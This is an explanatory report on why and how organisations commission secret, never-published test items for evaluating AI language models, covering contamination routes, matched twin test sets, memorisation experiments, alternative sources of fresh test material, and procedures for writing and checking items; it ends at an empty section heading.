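# Commissioning never-published material for AI evaluations

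## What unpublished test material protects against

Some organisations test artificial intelligence with questions, tasks or texts that they pay experts or authors to write and then keep secret. They do this to measure a model on material that cannot have been in its training data. This report calls such a collection a commissioned set, and each question, task or passage in it, together with its answer or marking guide, an item. The evaluator is the body that runs the test and reports the score, and the developer is the company or group that trains the model. Secrecy protects a score against only some kinds of leak, and which kinds depends on how language models learn and how people test them.

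### Benchmarks and training data

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the response equals the stored answer. The problems are a sample from a much larger body of possible problems, and the score matters only so far as it predicts performance on the rest. A model that has already read the answers can score well without the ability, and its score then fails to predict how it will do on other problems.

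A language model learns by predicting text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next token well. Most of the writing comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with publicly available training data, describes the process in detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, duplicates and pages not in English. The final mix for the main stage of training held 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code on the software-sharing site GitHub. Later stages used smaller collections with many worked problems and instructions paired with example answers.

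Companies reveal much less about their commercial models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources including Common Crawl, pages gathered by the company's own crawler, and some users' conversations. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size range and mentions datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where researchers post benchmarks. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found no developer that names the websites it crawls, so outsiders cannot check whether a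 crawl included a page containing a given test.

A published test can therefore enter training without anyone intending it, because a crawler may copy the page where its questions and answers are posted. Developers try to filter out known tests, but the usual filters look for long runs of identical characters or words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the Olmo 3 training data for test items. The data for one late stage of training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles; the Olmo team has since fixed the error. The researchers also found at least one text posing the same problem in different words for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming-competition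 site. The most effective single filter they tried removed 6.5% of these equivalents.

The MBPP figure should be interpreted with care, because keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented copies of its tasks but not equivalents written independently. One task is to flatten a nested list, a routine exercise for beginners, and the web would hold many versions of it even if nobody had published MBPP.

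### Five routes of contamination

Contamination means that a model gets information about the answers by some route other than the ability being tested. What counts as contamination therefore depends on what the test claims to measure. A test of medical knowledge is meant to reward wide reading, but in a test of clinical reasoning, a remembered diagnosis is contamination. An item is held-out if it is kept from the people and systems that train the model being tested.

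*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five routes by the remedy that each defeats. In four of them, the model receives information during training about the item itself (direct), the evidence from which the author wrote the item (derivative), the event that later settled the answer (temporal), or the general population of items to which this one belongs (distributional). In the fifth, the model receives the information during the test (acquired). Suppose, for example, that a hospital pays doctors to write questions for a test of clinical reasoning and keeps the questions secret.

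In the direct route, the test item itself reaches a model's training data. For example, a doctor posts a question and its answer on a discussion forum, a crawler copies the page, and the next model trains on it. Paraphrases and translations of the item also count as direct, even when no filter would catch them. Angulo and colleagues identify the direct route by asking, "would holding the benchmark out have prevented the exposure?"

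In the derivative route, the item stays secret but its source is public. A doctor takes a case from a medical journal, changes the patient's age and asks for the diagnosis. The article has been on the web for years, so the model can recall the diagnosis from it. Angulo and colleagues consider such a test contaminated from the moment it is created. They expect the same problem in any field where experts must document the truth publicly before anyone can write a question about it, such as genomics, law and cybersecurity. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) had already described a similar problem in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*. They warned that the text around an item on its original web page can reveal the answer, even when a person has labelled the item afresh. For example, if a test asks whether a product review is favourable, the page may show the star rating beside the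 review.

In the temporal route, the answer to an unpublished question later becomes public. For example, a doctor writes a question in January asking which of two drugs will do better in a trial, and the result is published in March. A model with training data up to June could answer from memory instead of using judgement, even though the question never left the hospital.

Distributional contamination can occur without a leak. A doctor writes a dozen dosage questions with new patients and new numbers, but the same few steps solve all of them, as well as thousands of textbook exercises. The model applies the familiar template and may fail as soon as a question departs from it. According to Angulo and colleagues, the score then reflects familiarity with a pattern rather than the reasoning the hospital wanted to measure.

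Finally, a model can find the answer while it takes the test. For example, the hospital might let the model work with files on a computer where somebody has left the marking guide in a neighbouring folder. A model with internet access may also find answers by web search. Whether this happens depends on what the model can reach in a given run, so the people who wrote the test cannot rule it out in advance.

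### What secrecy closes, and what original writing adds

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private, held-out test closes the direct route and no other. Part of this is true by definition, since they define the direct route as the exposure that holding out would have prevented. The substantive part is that the other four routes are real and stay open even when the test is private. The claim is slightly too strong. A web search cannot find an answer that is nowhere online, so keeping the test secret does close one branch of the acquired route for as long as the secrecy lasts.

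Evaluators seldom report which routes they have closed. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers code a set of developers' model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and based their percentages on 38 of these documents. Only 5% fully described controls on the direct route. None fully described controls on the derivative route, though 11% at least touched on it, and none covered all five routes. The percentages are rough because the two readers often disagreed about how to code a document, but they mostly agreed that the documents contained nothing about the derivative route.

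Commissioning an item protects it more than holding it out does, because the commissioner decides what goes into the item as well as who sees it. If the item does not come from public sources, a model cannot learn it indirectly by training on them. The hospital's doctor can invent a patient whose combination of findings appears in no published report, and a mathematician can devise a problem that nobody has posed, as in FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI. Where complete originality is impractical, Angulo and colleagues suggest items that a model can answer only by combining several sources. Paying for an item does not guarantee that it is original, since an author short of time can adapt a textbook exercise and produce an item that is secret but still derivative. Bean and colleagues therefore advise test-makers to check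 whether the source material of their items, or anything similar, already appears in common training data.

Whether a commissioned item prevents a model from learning the answer through later events depends on the item's subject. Later events don't reveal the answer to a self-contained mathematics problem, although somebody may independently publish the same result. A forecasting question is safe only while its outcome is unknown, and a new model's data can be very recent. Anthropic reports that some of the data for Claude Opus 5, released on 23 July 2026, dates from that same month.

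Training on older items can raise a model's score on a new item built on the same template, and Spiesberger and colleagues provide experimental evidence of this. They took MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, and trained a small version of Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half the model had never seen. When reworded copies made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items but didn't pose the same problem barely changed the score. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on those puzzles and by 6.5 on the others.

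Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the same benchmark but mostly not to related ones. The evidence on related benchmarks is weaker, because the one related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it, and a flat result there is not very informative. The gain within the same benchmark matters more for a commissioned set. If the evaluator publishes sample items, or a developer can read part of the set, the score on the withheld part may rise even if no withheld item has leaked. A set written by many authors, with items that have little in common, would probably be less affected than MuSR, but the experiments do not cover such a set.

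Evaluators can partly check for the template problem by altering test items. Before scoring, they decide on changes that should not matter to a model with the ability being tested, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant clause. They then report the scores on the original and altered items side by side. Angulo and colleagues treat a gap larger than chance would explain as evidence of distributional contamination, but not as proof.

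### New, unpublished and unseen

Descriptions of test material as "new" often conflate three properties: that an author wrote the item recently, that nobody has published it, and that no model has received it. An item can have some of these properties without the others. An old, unpublished examination paper isn't new, and a model may have received it, because developers also train on material that the public cannot read. OpenAI describes partnerships that can include access to non-public archives, and Anthropic lists acquired physical texts among its sources. A puzzle that went online this morning is new and published, but it is absent from the training data of any model whose training ended yesterday. Jacovi and colleagues point out that this advantage is brief, because the next model may have the puzzle in its training data, and the test-maker then needs a new one.

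A commissioned item begins with all three properties and loses the third on first use. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator reaches them through an API, an interface that sends the question to the developer and returns the response. Jacovi and colleagues observe that a test item stops being unknown the first time it is sent this way. The developer cannot tell that the text belongs to a test, so it cannot be relied on to set the text aside without being asked. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues (2024) that researchers who evaluated closed models through web interfaces had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

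A test item is exposed whenever a person or system outside the group that keeps it sees it. Exposure does not always lead to contamination. The developer may delete the question, or may have promised not to train on it; OpenAI, for example, reports that its use of ChatGPT conversations for training depends on users' settings and opt-outs. But the evaluator usually cannot observe what the developer does with the question, and Jacovi and colleagues recommend treating any test data that could have entered training as though it had. Withholding the answers only reduces the damage, since somebody at the developer may solve and label the question without knowing where it came from. In its new evaluation programme, the US standards agency NIST (2026) instead tests volunteers' models on blind data inside a sequestered environment.

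Commissioning a test set starts with a decision that existing tests are inadequate. A funder, who may also be a developer, pays for the work. Authors write the items, and reviewers check that they are correct, original and hard enough. Someone must set the number of items and the budget, and contracts must specify who owns the text and what its authors have consented to. From then on, the set's keepers guard it among authors, staff and suppliers, run it on models, and publish scores that outsiders cannot check by reading the questions. They also look for signs of a leak, for example by comparing scores on the set with scores on new items of matching difficulty. They retire the set when it has leaked or when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

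## Deciding whether to commission new material

Commissioning new items is worth considering only if they would give a different result from free published tests. One way to find out is to build a twin set of new items that match an existing test in content and difficulty. If a model scores higher on the published test than on the twin set, publication has probably raised its score.

### What twin sets have found

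Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* how the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k to match GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Paid writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one with a set number of steps, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Scale forbade them to use language models. Reviewers checked each draft, and other workers then solved it without seeing the writer's answer. Scale discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, which cut 2,108 drafts to 1,419, and a further audit left 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and large numbers are harder for models, so Scale dropped another 170 to make the two sets more alike. Scale paid workers about $180,000 to produce the final 1,205 problems.

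A score gap between a benchmark and its newly written twin is informative only if the two are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues asked 19 people to pick the one new problem out of five, and they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from the new GSM1k in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. The researchers also found little difference for two models that predate GSM8K, but this check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, too few to show which is harder.

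The researchers then ran more than sixty models on both sets. Their main prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K, and they repeated the test with examples from elsewhere. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models, and the changes in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
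| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

With sets of this size, a gap of two or three points can arise by chance. The larger drops were concentrated in certain model families, especially Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's smaller models, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets. The results also depended on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 3 points higher on the new set than on GSM8K with the main prompt, but 6 points lower with the other one. Its GSM8K accuracy was 19% with the main prompt and 76% with the other, probably because the automatic marker rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. An evaluator who commissions a twin set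 but uses only one prompt can therefore still misjudge a model.

A lower score on the new set does not show that the old items leaked. As a sign of memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K, and found only a moderate correlation (0.36) with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of having memorised the text. The developers of Llemma had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet the Llemma models' scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. A commissioned set prevents developers from choosing between versions in this way if they cannot run the test.

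The strongest models showed no drop, and the researchers lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. Their reason is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If they are right, a twin set is most informative when the items are hard for the models being tested.

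Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, found larger gaps on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote a closely matched set of new questions, which they call a retro-holdout, to stand in for questions the original test-makers could have held back. Of the twenty models they tested, some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the published questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The affected models included closed commercial ones, for which Zhang and colleagues had mostly found no such gap on arithmetic.

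The 16-point figure comes from a small part of TruthfulQA, the "non-adversarial" questions in its Misconceptions category. The test-makers produced the adversarial questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can apply the same filter to new questions. An organisation that expects to need a twin can avoid this problem by writing one large pool of items at the start and withholding a random part of it. Haimes and colleagues recommend doing this and regularly comparing the public and private parts.

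They also set a stricter standard for matching than Scale did. A retro-holdout has to pass four tests:

- Models older than the original test must find the two sets about equally hard.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart must do no better than chance.
- People must be unable to pick out the new item.
- A numerical measure of similarity in meaning must not separate the sets.

Their questions passed all four tests, but passing means only that a test failed to detect a difference, and the difficulty test was imprecise. The margin of error on the difference was 7 to 8 points for two of the three older models and under 3 for the third. Unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap, but it could account for some of the smaller ones. When Haimes and colleagues applied their tests to the 50 GSM1k problems that Scale had published, the trained model distinguished them from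 GSM8K slightly more often than chance would explain, so even careful and expensive matching can leave detectable differences.

The two studies show that scores on a published test can be 8 to 16 points too high. Both tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures cannot be used to correct the scores of current models.

### How answer length affects a leak

The items in both twin sets have short answers, a number in GSM1k and one of several options in the retro-holdout. Many other tests require long reasoning or code, and a leaked item might help less if the model has to reproduce a long solution. To investigate this, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text deliberately mixed with copies of the test items from MATH, a published benchmark of competition problems whose 5,000 test items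 come with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the number of copies ranged from none to 3,162. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, so they knew exactly what each one had read.

Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models. At around a hundred copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. For the largest model, a hundred copies amount to about 2% of its training text, far more than a single stray web page would contribute. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. In contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on leaked items also raised scores on unseen items from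 the same benchmark. They used a much more capable model, which may explain the difference.

Length matters because a model must get every token right to recite a memorised solution. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. If each correct token has a 99% chance of being drawn at temperature 1, the model completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

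A fixed 99% is too simple, because a model recognises a memorised text better the further into it it gets. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with the formula

L(t) ≈ E + A·t^(−α)

Here L(t) is the loss at position t, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. The loss never falls below E, A sets the size of the part that shrinks, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. The chance of reciting the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of the losses. If E is above zero, every extra token adds at least E to the sum, and the chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is 1 or less, the sum still grows without limit, but more slowly. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the sum levels off, and so does the chance, however long the solution is. Heavily contaminated models came close to this last case at low temperature, where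 length made almost no difference to their scores.

Long answers therefore can't replace secrecy, but the results bear on the choice of format. Multiple-choice items are the most exposed, since a model needs to memorise only one option. A long derivation that ends in a single number is only somewhat safer, because a model that has memorised the number can skip the derivation. Length gives more protection if the marker grades the whole output, as with a proof or a working program. A high temperature also helps, but evaluators cannot always set it. Haimes and colleagues note that their setting may not have applied to OpenAI's chat models. A commissioner can also ask writers for two versions of each item, with different numbers, and keep one version back. In these experiments, changing the numbers exposed memorisation every time.

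The thresholds may not carry over to commercial models, which are much larger. In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text weakened the leak's effect, and commercial developers train on a lot of text.

### Text published after training

Cheaper sources of test material offer some of the protection of a commissioned set, but each gives something up.

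The simplest alternative is text that nobody had published when the model's training ended. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 samples of news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code from July 2026. They used them to compare 80 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the later training that makes a model follow instructions. The samples contain no questions. The score is the compression rate, which measures how well a model predicts each text:

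compression rate = 100 × B / (8n)

B is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, and n is the length of the text in bytes of 8 bits each. Better predictions need fewer bits. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best overall result, 6.00%, meaning that its predictions would shrink an average text to 6% of its original size.

Measuring how well a model predicts new text requires no commissioned authors, answer keys or secrecy, and the evaluator can repeat the test every month with newer text. Models that predicted scientific papers and code well also tended to score well on MMLU, a published multiple-choice test of knowledge. The rank correlation between compression rate and MMLU score was −0.88, which is negative because a lower compression rate means better prediction. Some of that correlation must come from model size, since larger models do better on both measures.

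The main drawback is that a compression rate cannot show whether a model can diagnose a patient or carry out an instruction, which is why Tan and colleagues restrict the method to base models. The method also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, and Haimes and colleagues report that companies such as OpenAI no longer supply these through their APIs. A recent date also does not guarantee that the text is new. Tan and colleagues point out that a model may have been trained on an earlier copy of the same content, and that developers do not always give exact dates for their training data.

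### Items written by machine

Language models can also write the items. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FLAME that produced 1,854 multiple-choice questions on machine learning and finance from five textbooks for $515. Gemini 3.1 Pro built a chain of reasoning steps from the concepts in a chapter, then wrote a question that the chain would answer. Claude Opus 4.6 checked each step and sent faulty questions back for repair. Checking an existing solution is easier than solving a problem, so this order makes the answers more reliable.

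Experts then spent 118 hours inspecting samples. Among randomly chosen questions, they found 3 wrong answers out of 100 in machine learning, none out of 80 in corporate finance and none out of 22 in personal finance. The personal finance result is weak evidence, because a sample of 22 could contain no errors even if one question in ten were wrong. Human authors also make mistakes, and Scale threw out about a third of its writers' drafts when a second person reached a different answer.

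FLAME's main advantage over commissioning is that an evaluator can afford to replace the whole set whenever it may have leaked. But its questions come from published textbooks, so a model may have learned the material from those same books, which is the derivative route that Angulo and colleagues describe. Islam and colleagues tested for contamination by hiding one of the wrong options and asking models to guess it. The models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks. This suggests they had not memorised the questions, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was unfamiliar to them.

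Using models to write questions also weakens secrecy. An evaluator that uses commercial models sends every question and answer to their developers' computers before testing begins. Islam and colleagues did this with two commercial models, then included both among the models they tested. They acknowledge that the quality of the questions also depends on the models that write them. This matters most to an evaluator that wants questions the best current models cannot answer. An evaluator could keep the questions private by running an open model on its own computers, but it would then depend on that model's abilities.

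### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no answer to leak. Two offshoots of FrontierMath, FrontierMath Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, are based on this idea. Such problems can be public, so anyone can attempt them and inspect the results. The organisers also don't need to pay anyone to write or guard answers. A solution is valuable in itself, unlike the answer to an ordinary test item, which is useful only for marking.

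Marking is harder, because there is no stored answer to compare with. For some problems, the solution is an object with certain properties, and a program can check whether a proposed object has them. Others need a proof, which experts or a proof-checking program must verify. The organisers cannot know in advance how hard a problem is, or even whether it has a solution, so a score of two problems out of twenty is difficult to interpret. A problem that no model solves does not help to distinguish between models. Once somebody publishes a solution, the problem can no longer be used to test later models. A problem listed as open may also already have a solution in an overlooked paper, in which case a model may have found the answer rather than worked it out.

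### Private material an organisation already owns

Many organisations own unpublished documents, such as a hospital's records, a bank's reports or a software company's code. They can test models on this material without paying authors, and it may be closer than an invented exercise to the work they want a model to do. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported prediction loss, the average loss per token, on internal code that they had held out from training. A lower loss means better prediction.

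The two companies' figures are not on the same scale, possibly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 24-byte line of code, so each needs 12 bits to encode it. If one model divides the line into four tokens and the other into six, their losses are 3 and 2 bits per token, although they predicted the line equally well. Dividing by the number of bytes instead, as Tan and colleagues do, gives 0.5 bits per byte for both.

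That correction is not enough here, because each company measured its models on its own code, and compression rates depend on the kind of text. Tan and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B had a compression rate of 3.2% on C++ files, 4.2% on Python and 7.9% on Markdown, which programmers use for documentation. The seven models of similar size that they highlight differed much less from one another on any one of these file types than Gemma-4-31B did across the three. One company's figure could therefore be lower than the other's simply because its code contained less documentation. A company's code may also be easy for its models to predict because it resembles older code in their training data, or because the models wrote some of it.

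Prediction loss is also very sensitive to leaks. In the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, a single copy of the test in the training data hardly changed the number of problems a model solved, but it considerably lowered the loss on the test text. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than the researchers' estimate for an uncontaminated model with unlimited training. A company that uses loss on private code must therefore keep every copy of that code out of training, and outsiders have to trust that it did.

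Internal material is best suited to comparing successive models from one company on a fixed text. Comparing models from two companies requires running both on the same material, and neither company is likely to give its code to the other. An independent evaluator can make this comparison with a set that it commissions and keeps.

### When commissioning is worth its price

The decision depends on what the score is for. Someone who only wants to know which of several models is best may be able to use a published test, since inflated scores need not change the order. Xiao and Cheng (2026), cited by Tan and colleagues, concluded that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards. The case for new material is stronger when the score itself matters, as when a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above a threshold. An error of 8 to 16 points could then lead to the wrong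 decision about safeguards.

If a published test covers the right ability, it makes sense to try altered versions of its items before replacing the test, since this takes little work. A large drop in the score is a good reason to commission new items. A small drop is less conclusive, because a model may have learned the template as well as the wording.

Expert review may be enough when items are faulty rather than leaked, but it cannot make a published item secret again. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes faulty items in SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software projects. Some of its automatic checks rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and filter out bad ones. It published the result as SWE-bench Verified, which it has since stopped using.

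Commissioning is worth its price when all of the following hold:

- The decision depends on the level of the score, and a plausible amount of inflation could change it.
- The ability shows only in answers to questions or in completed tasks, so that measuring how well a model predicts new text would miss it.
- The items are hard for the models being tested, and need expert knowledge that machine-written questions do not reliably capture.
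- The evaluator needs known answers and a range of difficulty, which unsolved problems cannot provide.
- The evaluator can keep the set secret long enough to use it many times.

The cost of each result depends largely on how many models an evaluator can test before the items leak. Scale's $180,000 comes to less than $3,000 for each model that Zhang and colleagues tested, but an evaluator who tested only one model before the leak would have paid the full amount for one score. If a set is likely to leak after one or two uses, it is usually better to use machine-written items that can be replaced each time and spend the money on experts to check them.

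## Getting the material written and checked

Commissioned sets usually go through the same steps in the same order. The evaluator recruits authors and sends them a written brief. The authors draft items, somebody checks that each draft is new, and a second expert solves it without seeing the answer. The author then revises the item until the evaluator accepts or drops it. Epoch AI took most of these steps with FrontierMath, but nineteen months after announcing the benchmark it found errors in 42% of the problems.

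### Authors and the brief

Authors must know a field well enough to invent something in it. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad problem writers, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Every problem had to be new and unpublished. A program had to be able to check the answer, which could be an exact integer or an object such as a matrix or an algebraic expression. The problem also had to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

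The guessproof rule excludes yes-or-no questions, so an author who starts from a theorem has to find a large number or a complicated object that is hard to compute without understanding the theorem. One published sample asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. This format makes marking cheap and objective, but it leaves out proofs, which are central to research mathematics. Also, if the stored answer is off by even one, the program rejects every correct response.

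The hardest problems had a different brief. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium in 2025. Each was to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research. They would then work with colleagues in neighbouring fields on stronger versions that resisted current AI strategies, and a panel of judges would assess the results. A technique known to a handful of specialists is unlikely to be in textbooks, but the mathematician who uses it has often published it in a paper that a model may have been trained on.

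Authors often don't notice what they have left out of a question. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in 168 tests. They argue that experts leave requirements unstated because they take context for granted. In the mathematics tests, 65% of the major faults were in the wording of the question rather than in the answer or the marking. A good brief therefore asks authors to define every term and state every convention, such as whether zero counts as a natural number.

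### Checking that an item is new

The simplest originality check is to search the web for distinctive phrases from the draft. This finds copies but misses the same problem written in different words or notation. The filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested also missed such versions. Finding them requires someone who knows the literature. Even an expert's search can't prove that no earlier version exists, so some test-makers have added other evidence.

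Rein and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could look up the answers to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They have since published the set, so it is no longer secret, but the way they produced it is a useful example. They commissioned the questions from people who held doctorates or were studying for them, then gave each question to three skilled people from other fields, who could use the whole web except AI assistants. These people spent more than half an hour on a question on average and got 34% right, against 25% for guessing. This shows that a capable outsider cannot easily find the answers, but an answer may still be on the web, in a specialist paper that a model has read and the outsider never found.

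OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether models can find and fix mistakes in laboratory work, draws its new material from biologists' own experience. According to OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had personally used. If they had adapted a procedure from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions on each of 52 procedures. Many of the questions were about a subtle error or a small deviation, and independent experts reviewed the questions.

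Much of this knowledge is shared between colleagues in the lab and never published, so a model has less to recall. But a reviewer cannot easily confirm an answer without repeating the experiment. OpenAI also gave the questions to twelve other experts, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. That could mean the questions are very hard, or that some of the reference answers reflect one laboratory's experience.

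Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pools more than a hundred runs of various models on the 290 private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a search tool, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. Epoch AI's explanation is that some problems require the solver to adapt obscure published results, though the systems also differed in other ways. A problem can therefore be new even though the main result needed to solve it is public. Whether that matters depends on whether the test is meant to measure knowledge of the literature or reasoning without it.

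### Independent solving and acceptance

The most informative check on an answer is for a second expert to solve the item blind, without seeing the author's solution. A reviewer who reads the solution first tends to adopt the author's interpretation, which makes ambiguities harder to notice. A blind solver may read the question differently and reach another answer. Scale AI used blind solving for its arithmetic problems, which took minutes to solve. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days, so solving every problem blind would have added a lot of work. They describe a peer review in which mathematicians verified correctness, looked for ambiguities and shortcuts, and assessed the difficulty ratings.

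In GPQA, one expert answered each question blind and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the revised version blind. The experts chose the stored answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding cases where the expert recognised a clear mistake of their own after seeing the writer's explanation. In the remaining quarter of cases, either the stored answer was wrong or disputable, or the question was too hard for a specialist in the same field. One can't tell which from these figures alone.

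Evaluators need a rule for disagreements over an item's answer before the work begins, because an author who has spent days on an item will defend it. One workable rule is to accept an item if two blind solvers match the stored answer, and otherwise to send it to a third expert. If the author then cannot resolve the disagreement in writing, the evaluators drop the item. A new solver should attempt any substantially revised item, since revisions can introduce new errors.

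Two reviewers working independently on the same items also make it possible to estimate how many errors both have missed. If one finds n₁ faulty items, the other finds n₂, and m items appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faulty items and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together they found 18, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking, releasing and recapturing animals. The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Subtle errors escape both reviewers more often than this assumption implies, so the true total is probably higher.

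### Authors who draft with a model

An author can save hours by asking a language model for a draft, and the evaluator may never find out. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The figure does not carry over to mathematicians inventing research problems, because the summaries were easy for models and dull for people to write. Models would have been little help with research problems in 2024, but they now solve most of FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the temptation to use them has grown.

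Drafting with a model undermines the reasons for commissioning new material. The model draws on patterns in its training data, so the item is likely to follow a template that it and similar models have already learned. The model can also predict its own wording more easily, which may give it an advantage over other models in the evaluation. Using a chat service also discloses the item, often with its answer, to the company that runs the service, which may train on it.

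Scale AI forbade its writers to use language models, but an evaluator cannot enforce a ban by checking the finished text, because software that claims to detect machine writing misses some of it and flags some human writing. It is more useful to ask authors for their working notes and earlier drafts, and to have them explain in a short conversation where the idea came from. These checks take time, but they also catch authors who adapted a textbook exercise. A complete ban is hard on authors who write in a second language. An evaluator can let them correct their English with an open model on a computer the evaluator controls, which keeps the text private, but should still require that the idea and the solution come from the author.

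### Screening drafts against current models

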